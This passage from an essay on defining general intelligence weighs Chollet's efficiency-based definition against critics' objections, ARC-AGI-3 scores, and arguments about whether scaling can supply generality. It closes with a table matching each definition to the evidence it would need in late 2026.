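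They answer the point about data by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess skill, but for Chollet, intelligence is the difference between taking one year and taking ten. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that a baby learns from so little that it must be recognising patterns, whereas a model relies on the amount of data. Her conclusion is too quick, since models that solve unfamiliar puzzles from three examples are recognising patterns too.

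Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, attacks the definition because a big enough lookup table could do every task without having any intelligence, as Block had argued. Maudlin adds that treating people and machines differently isn't biased, because we know that they came about differently. Shoppers can identify fruit at a glance, but they should look more closely if they know that somebody has been making convincing imitations. This is a good reason to demand more evidence from a machine. He also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce good outputs without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

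Other critics focus on goals and bodies. Will Conner suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. Chen and his co-authors reply that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as always answering correctly when asked, would be intelligent even if it never acted unprompted. They add that a brain in a vat could be intelligent. Daniel Story points out that if general intelligence means doing what people can do, and people use their minds to control their bodies, a brain in a vat doesn't qualify.

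ARC-AGI-3 was a harder problem for them a few weeks later, when the best models scored 0.5% on games that people can learn without instructions. If "almost all" cognitive tasks include learning a simple game, the claim was premature in February. The claim is much stronger now, but models are still weak at open-ended work.

### Structures that scale might not supply

Some writers think no amount of scaling will produce generality, because it depends on several different things at once. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 constraints drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is that symbols must connect to things in the world. Without that connection, a machine couldn't be a witness or sign a contract, for example. Bakshi argues that these constraints belong to different levels of description, none of which reduces to another, so progress on one doesn't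 bring progress on the rest.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Economics doesn't usefully reduce to physics, yet physical processes produced every economy. Similarly, one training process might satisfy constraints that take four disciplines to describe. Bakshi does offer five predictions with conditions that would refute them, which is more than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found in the strong scaling hypothesis.

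Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, grants that scale has been "triumphant" at covering many tasks, but argues that people still have to choose a model's design, its training settings and often its prompts. Kriuk adds that a Transformer can't change its own structure to suit a problem, even when a decision tree would work better. This limit matters less than it seems, because a Transformer can write a decision tree as a program and run it, much as Schema's models turn a game into code. The point about human choices is stronger, since people designed Schema.

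### What each definition requires of scaling

Chollet's definition could also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one kind of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Definitions based on performance may instead be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

| General intelligence means | Broad training must produce | Evidence in late 2026 |
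|---|---|---|
| Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | fast learning of unfamiliar skills | strong on puzzles and games, unclear elsewhere; pretraining itself is very inefficient |
| Doing almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and his co-authors) | wide competence, at any cost in data | strong where answers are checkable, weaker on open-ended work |
| Doing most economically valuable work (Sarma and colleagues) | reliable performance of whole jobs | puzzle scores don't settle it |
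| Meeting many separate structural requirements (Bakshi) | every one of those structures | disputed, since supporters of scaling deny that they are all needed |

OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, much as Sarma and colleagues do. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the company published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work.

The assumption of generality is most demanding under ARC Prize's definition, which requires a model to learn new tasks no matter how many it was trained on. Under the economic definition, training on more tasks can partly substitute for this ability. If the training data include examples of nearly everything accountants do, a model might do an accountant's job without being good at handling unfamiliar tasks, though it might struggle when tax rules change.
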